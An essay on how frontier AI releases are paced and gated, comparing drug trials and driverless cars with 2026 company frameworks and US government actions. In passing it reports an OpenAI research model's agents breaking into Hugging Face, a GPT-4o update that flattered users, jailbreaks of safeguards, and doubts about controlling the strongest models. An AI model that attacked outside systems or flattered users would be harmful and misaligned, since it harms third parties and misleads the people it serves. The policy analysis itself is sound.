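Delaying pretraining gains so little because other research continues. Staff can use the six weeks to find better methods, then recover most of the lost time by applying them to the delayed model. A waiting period has a similar weakness, since researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But a company that keeps to the waiting period loses time with every new model, and a fixed wait takes up a larger share of each interval as the intervals shrink. In the six-model example, 14 days is about 4% of the first interval and 19% of the last.

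Amodei anticipated the complaint that six weeks is short. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on that post, added that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

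Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead for Anthropic, yet it can leave the date of dangerous AI almost unchanged. The estimate of two to three days measures only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft, the delay may be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day.

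The estimates cast more doubt on Amodei's larger hope of gaining an extra year or two before AI reaches the critical levels of capability. Gould and Bostock point out that even a 60-day wait, more than four times as long as Anthropic's, gains only about a third of a year. All these figures come from one group's model, and nobody can check it against a past case of AI automating AI research. The model also assumes very fast progress, and if research speeds up less than it predicts, people will have more time anyway.

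Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until people can monitor and understand AI better. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower value means a better model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but consider other limits better. A developer could manipulate the measure, and Pachocki notes that it ignores improvements made after pretraining. But unlike a delay in release, such a limit would also apply to models that a company never intended to release.

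### Does holding models back concentrate power?

Some people would accept a permanent gap between the models companies use internally and those they release. Mills describes a proposal to keep frontier models inside the top companies, which would offer outsiders products for business, science and mathematics. The companies would decide who benefits from the strongest AI, and could use it against rivals and customers who have only weaker models. Altman's argument against letting a few companies control superintelligence applies to this proposal.

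The same companies have also warned American policymakers about the risks of open-weight models, the main alternative source of powerful AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The article reports that researchers, start-ups and other supporters of open models answered that competition and scientific progress depend on broad access. Closed developers stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open ones, though their warnings may still be correct. A company that argues against open models while keeping its best model to itself is asking others to trust it a great deal.

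Keeping models inside the company also makes their faults easier to hide. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI knew it was responsible. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's own network, no outside victim could have reported anything, and the public would have depended on OpenAI to disclose what had happened.

A company can also inform people without releasing a model. It can report accidents, let outside evaluators work on its premises, or publish what its internal models can do, as Anthropic did with Model 2. These measures can give much of the warning that a release would. Governments and companies, for example, prepared for Mythos Preview when very few people could use it. But people learn less this way about effects that appear only when millions use a system, such as emotional dependence.

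Publishing information about a model does not by itself give outsiders any of the model's power. Hosted access gives them some, but the developer keeps control of the model. Publishing the weights gives them more, but also empowers attackers. The argument for releasing models to share power is therefore strongest when the developer can manage a model's dangers. If the employees who spoke to Mills are right that nobody can reliably control the strongest models, releasing those models would spread the danger along with the power.

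That is also a reason for the company not to use such a model itself. A developer gains no advantage over the public from a model it has stopped running. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, so neither its own staff nor anyone else could use the model.

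## Who should decide when the next step is taken?

OpenAI alone decided to keep testing the model that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI alone decided to lock it away afterwards. Companies that sell other risky products rarely have so much freedom. Drug makers, driverless-car companies and a start-up whose AI prescribes acne treatments also introduce their products in stages. Their experience suggests that a staged introduction needs five parts if it is to protect people:

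1. An entry condition that the developer must meet before anyone outside uses the product.
2. Limited exposure, so that a fault can hurt only a few people, with enough time between stages for the fault to appear.
3. Measured outcomes, chosen before the stage begins.
4. A stopping rule that fixes in advance which results will end the trial or send the product back a stage.
5. A judge other than the seller, with the power to refuse the next step.

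A company can release a model in stages without having most of these parts. If it offers the model to 1,000 people in March, 100,000 in April and everyone in May, regardless of what happens along the way, it is only following a timetable. Early users encounter the faults sooner, but this doesn't make anyone else safer.

### How drug trials do it

In the United States, a company that wants to try a new drug on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The company may begin the trial after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The trials then grow in phases.

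| Phase | Typical number of people | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Which doses are safe? |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and what are its side effects? |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than a placebo or an existing treatment? |
| After approval | Everyone who takes it | Does it cause rare or slow harm? |

Before a large drug trial, the company has to state what it will measure, so it can't pick whichever results look good at the end. In many large trials, a committee of outside experts checks the results partway through and recommends stopping if the results cross a limit set at the start. The FDA can also halt a trial, and it decides whether the drug goes on sale. Only about one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market, and drug companies expect most of their products to fail. Given that record, an AI developer's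 report that its latest model has passed every test deserves scrutiny.

The time between steps matters as much as their size. In March 2006, doctors in London gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy men at intervals of about ten minutes. Animal tests had shown no cause for alarm. All six men had received the drug before the first fell ill, and all six suffered organ failure, though they survived. If the doctors had waited a day after dosing the first man, the other five would not have been harmed. OpenAI made a milder version of this mistake with the GPT-4o update that flattered users, which it had released to everyone by the time it received complaints.

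### Acne prescriptions and driverless cars

A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the stages: a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin.

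If the physician finds no bad prescription among the first 100, the true rate of bad prescriptions could still be about 3%, since at that rate a run of 100 good ones would happen about one time in twenty. After 500 good prescriptions, the rate could still be about 0.6%. That is probably low enough for acne creams, where a wrong choice usually means a rash and another appointment, but it would not be low enough for a drug that could kill. The limits of 100 and 500 are numbers of patients, not mistakes, so they protect later patients only if a bad record among the first 500 would stop the pilot.

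Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, has a much longer record. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. American regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated cars, so outsiders can check Waymo's crash count. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. At the American rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have only about three over the same distance.

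A good average also did not show that Waymo's cars were ready for every kind of road. On 11 November California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody crashed or got hurt. California acted on near misses without waiting for an injury, and it withdrew permission only for freeways, where the trouble had occurred. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

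An outside judge also needs its own access to the evidence. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, after one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the accident. A regulator that saw only what an AI company sent it could be misled in the same way.

### Where AI models differ

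Each of these products does one job, but on the day of its release a general-purpose AI model may write software for a bank, answer a patient's questions and help a student cheat. No single measure, such as injury crashes per mile, can show whether that release is going well. Limiting the number of users also protects people less than it does in a drug trial, where only those who take the drug can suffer from it, because one person with a good hacking tool can harm millions who have never used it.

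Results from a small trial of an AI model may not hold later. Once someone publishes a way around the model's safeguards, anyone can use it, and the rate of misuse in the trial no longer predicts the rate after it. A drug that harms one patient in a thousand, by contrast, will probably go on harming about one in a thousand. Developers also change their models after release, whereas a drug company has to sell the pill it tested.

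AI developers have some advantages over drug companies. They can withdraw a hosted model from everyone at once and collect a million conversations in days. They can also stage a release by type of use, as Anthropic did when it let only vetted defenders use Mythos 5's hacking skills. California set a good precedent for this by treating freeways and city streets separately.

The strongest reason not to copy the drug approval system in full is that it is too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. A useful review of an AI model has to finish within weeks, because open-weight models have been catching up with the best closed ones in two to ten months. A review as long as a drug's would end years after anyone could download an equivalent model.

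### Company frameworks

AI companies' own safety frameworks set real conditions for taking the next step, such as the safeguards OpenAI requires before it sells a model that could add to the risk of severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But the company writes the conditions, runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also loosened their rules as models approached them.

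Gipiškis and colleagues explain why this is a poor arrangement even when everyone involved is honest. Deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgement. They argue that under the EU's AI Act, neither the safety team nor its managers should make the moral judgement alone, and that they should find out what society as a whole accepts. In older fields an engineer can often look up the answer in a technical standard that legislators have approved, but nobody has written such a standard for the most capable AI models.

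California has given the companies' promises some legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and lets the state fine them for breaking their own rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. A developer can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI took in every 13 minutes in the summer of 2026.

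### What the American government did in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, to use classified tests to decide how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer of such a model may then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. Under the order, none of this can be used as authority for a mandatory licence.

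An earlier draft would have given the government more time. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that the draft Trump rejected in May allowed 90 days, while some people in the industry had pushed for 14. An essay in Just Security, a law and policy journal, says he pulled the draft hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had suggested that spring vetting models "just like an FDA drug". The FDA also has 30 days to consider a first trial in people, but it can refuse the trial, and if it allows one, the company may give the drug only to a small group. Under the order, the 30 days end regardless of what the government finds.

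The essay's author nevertheless considers the order a solid foundation, because it creates a government test for dangerous hacking ability, and wants the review to become mandatory. The order also helps defenders use the time. It sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable AI tools. Few such organisations had been among the first to receive Anthropic's model.

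#### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The government first intervened without this framework, which agencies had until 1 August to design. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5, which had been on public sale for three days, and Mythos 5. Export controls restrict what Americans may send abroad or share with foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners' use of Fable 5, but it cut off everyone's access to the models. Anthropic restored both on 1 July.

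According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the decision was apparently prompted by Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The newsletter called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it wasn't based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. It also objected that the government had acted after release, when customers already depended on the model, and that the administration's quarrel with Anthropic made its motive hard to judge. The Defense Department had been fighting the company since February and wanted to label it a risk to the government's supply chain.

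The danger may still have been real. Anthropic had conceded at the launch that it could probably not rule out ways around its safeguards. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank very hostile to Trump, allows that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But no criterion was published, so outsiders cannot tell what standard the models failed to meet on 12 June or had met by 1 July.

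#### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Two weeks after the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, OpenAI had a new family of models, GPT-5.6, ready for general release. At the government's request, on 26 June it released the models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

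OpenAI agreed to the limit, and the order describes the whole process as voluntary. The think tank's article argues that it was voluntary only in name, because OpenAI had just seen from Anthropic's treatment what could happen to a company that displeased the administration. That seems right, although nobody can show what OpenAI would have done otherwise. Still, the release combined limited exposure with an outside judge in a way that no earlier release by an American developer had. What the judge measured during those 12 days is not public.

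The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objected to the secrecy that month. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, found in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two pieces are not independent. But The Information also reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release the details, so the basic complaint doesn't depend on Conner.

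### Proposals for an outside gate

In his June essay, Amodei proposed rules closer to those for aircraft. Developers would have to submit any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power to a qualified outside tester. The tester would check for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research automated enough to speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.

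Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, added a proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its promises, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. The judge could then see models that a company never releases, which tests before release don't cover. In November, Amodei wrote that such evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He also listed five principles for a law, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A law with an independent judge would at least let someone else examine that assumption before each release.

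Aviation regulation also offers a bad precedent. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Private testers who compete for AI companies' business could face similar pressure to be lenient. An AI company should not be able to choose a more lenient tester. This matters more than whether the industry pays for the testing. Drug companies' fees cover almost half of the FDA's budget, but a drug company can't take its application to a more lenient regulator.

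On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on development itself. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI favours perplexity, the text-prediction score that Pachocki had proposed, as its "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI would set the first threshold by people's ability to keep monitoring the models.

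The post does not set the first limit, name anyone to check that developers respect it, or specify a penalty. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh, because a company that has publicly accepted the principle will find it harder to oppose a law that supplies these details. In another policy statement, OpenAI asked governments to set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop, and supported mandatory national requirements.

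The table sets these arrangements beside drug trials.

| Arrangement | Entry condition | Limited exposure | Measured outcomes | Stopping rule | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Laboratory and animal results | Dozens of people, then hundreds, then thousands | Chosen before the trial | Set before the trial | The FDA |
| Company frameworks | Safeguards against listed dangers | If the company chooses | The company's own tests | Yes, but the company can rewrite it | None |
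| Executive Order 14409 | A classified hacking threshold | The government, then trusted partners | Hacking ability, in secret | None | The NSA classifies models but can't refuse them |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | None | None published | None published | The Commerce Department |
| First release of GPT-5.6 | None published | Selected partners for 12 days | None published | None published | The administration, informally |
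| Amodei's proposals | Outside tests for four dangers | Not required | Test results and reported incidents | The government may block or reverse a release | A government agency or licensed testers |
| OpenAI's November proposal | Proof of safeguards at each threshold | Not required | Perplexity, and whether people can monitor the model | Wait at the threshold, whose level is undecided | Not named |

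In June the government could stop a model, but it had no public rule for using that power. OpenAI's proposal outlines a rule without assigning anyone to apply it. Amodei's proposals are the most complete, but they concentrate on the decision before release and do not make wider access depend on what happened to the first users, as a drug's move to phase 3 depends on its phase 2 results. A law could add this fairly easily by requiring, for example, that a model above the threshold be available only to a limited group for several weeks and that the outside tester see the results.

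### Secret rules and missing numbers

An outside body that decides when a model is released can abuse that power. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases. In one, an administration secretly gives the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. In the other, it delays one company's model but not that of a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Developers can also do little to defend themselves. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out in its WSGR Data Advisor that the order sets no deadlines for the government's responses, and that the classified record leaves a developer few ways to contest the label "covered frontier model".

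Some secrecy is reasonable. If developers knew the test questions, they could train their models to do well on them, and a detailed list of hacking tasks might help attackers. But an examiner can keep the questions secret and still publish the pass mark, the result and the reasons for a refusal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto. Congress would probably have to act in any case. A second Just Security essay argues that the courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that had no plausible basis in statute.

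A published pass mark needs a number, or at least a test that two examiners would apply in the same way. In aviation, a failure that would destroy a large airliner must have a probability of less than about one in a billion per hour of flight. Engineers can estimate that probability because they know how often the parts fail and how the parts depend on one another. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives numbers for the size of the harm but not for its acceptable probability, and no known method could calculate how likely a language model is to cause such harm. When Anthropic rates a risk as "low" and METR agrees, both are making judgements.

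Demanding exact numbers could delay any rule for years, or produce a rule about whatever is easy to measure. Perplexity, for example, is easy to measure, but it indicates how capable a model is, not how dangerous. It would be better to start with things people can count, such as the share of simulated attacks a monitor catches or the hours an outside team needs to get around the safeguards. These figures would let outsiders see whether the judge had treated two companies alike, though they would not prove a model safe.

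### Who gains from the rules

Rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the AI race, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to regulate the industry and slow that race. The company has had two profitable quarters in a row and talks of a possible $30 trillion market. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse it of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation for its own benefit.

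This could happen through the cost of compliance. If a round of outside testing cost $10 million (an invented figure), it would equal 0.025% of annual revenue for a company that earns $40 billion and 50% for one that earns $20 million. Amodei's computing threshold would exempt most small developers, since they can't afford such large training runs. But it will eventually exempt dangerous models too, because the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. Lawmakers would have to lower the threshold over time or tie it to what a model can do, and either change would bring more small companies under the rules.

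Limited release also favors the trusted partners who get a model early, because they can repair their software and build products with it before others can. A regulator could reduce that advantage by choosing partners based on how many people their systems protect, publishing their names and limiting early access to defensive work, though the executive order requires none of these measures.

### Developers outside the rules

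American rules do not control when a Chinese company publishes its weights. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by a geopolitical forecasting firm, warned after the limited launch of GPT-5.6 that such restrictions could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. The risk depends on the kind of delay. If every American model waits 30 days for review, the American lead in public models shrinks by 30 days once, not by another 30 days with each model, because the interval between launches stays the same.

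Even one such loss is large compared with recent leads. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after the closed model it matched came out. If a 30-day review had delayed the closed model and Moonshot had kept to its date, the public would have had 34 days to prepare instead of 64. Defenders with access during the review would still have had the full 64 days. A review is therefore much more useful if the government shares what it learns with the people who have to prepare.

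Open weights are also a problem inside the United States. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only limited legal room to regulate them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still reduce the risk, but only if applied at the right points. Nobody can recall published weights, so an outside body that judges releases has to act before publication.

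National rules still have some use, because the developers with the most capable models are still American and their models are the first to present each new danger. A gate that covers only those developers would have covered Mythos Preview and the model that attacked Hugging Face, provided it applied to internal testing. But it can't keep a capability from spreading later, which would need an agreement between governments. Altman asked the UN Security Council in September for shared international standards, and the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would let each government warn the other after an accident, but wouldn't let it stop the other's next release.
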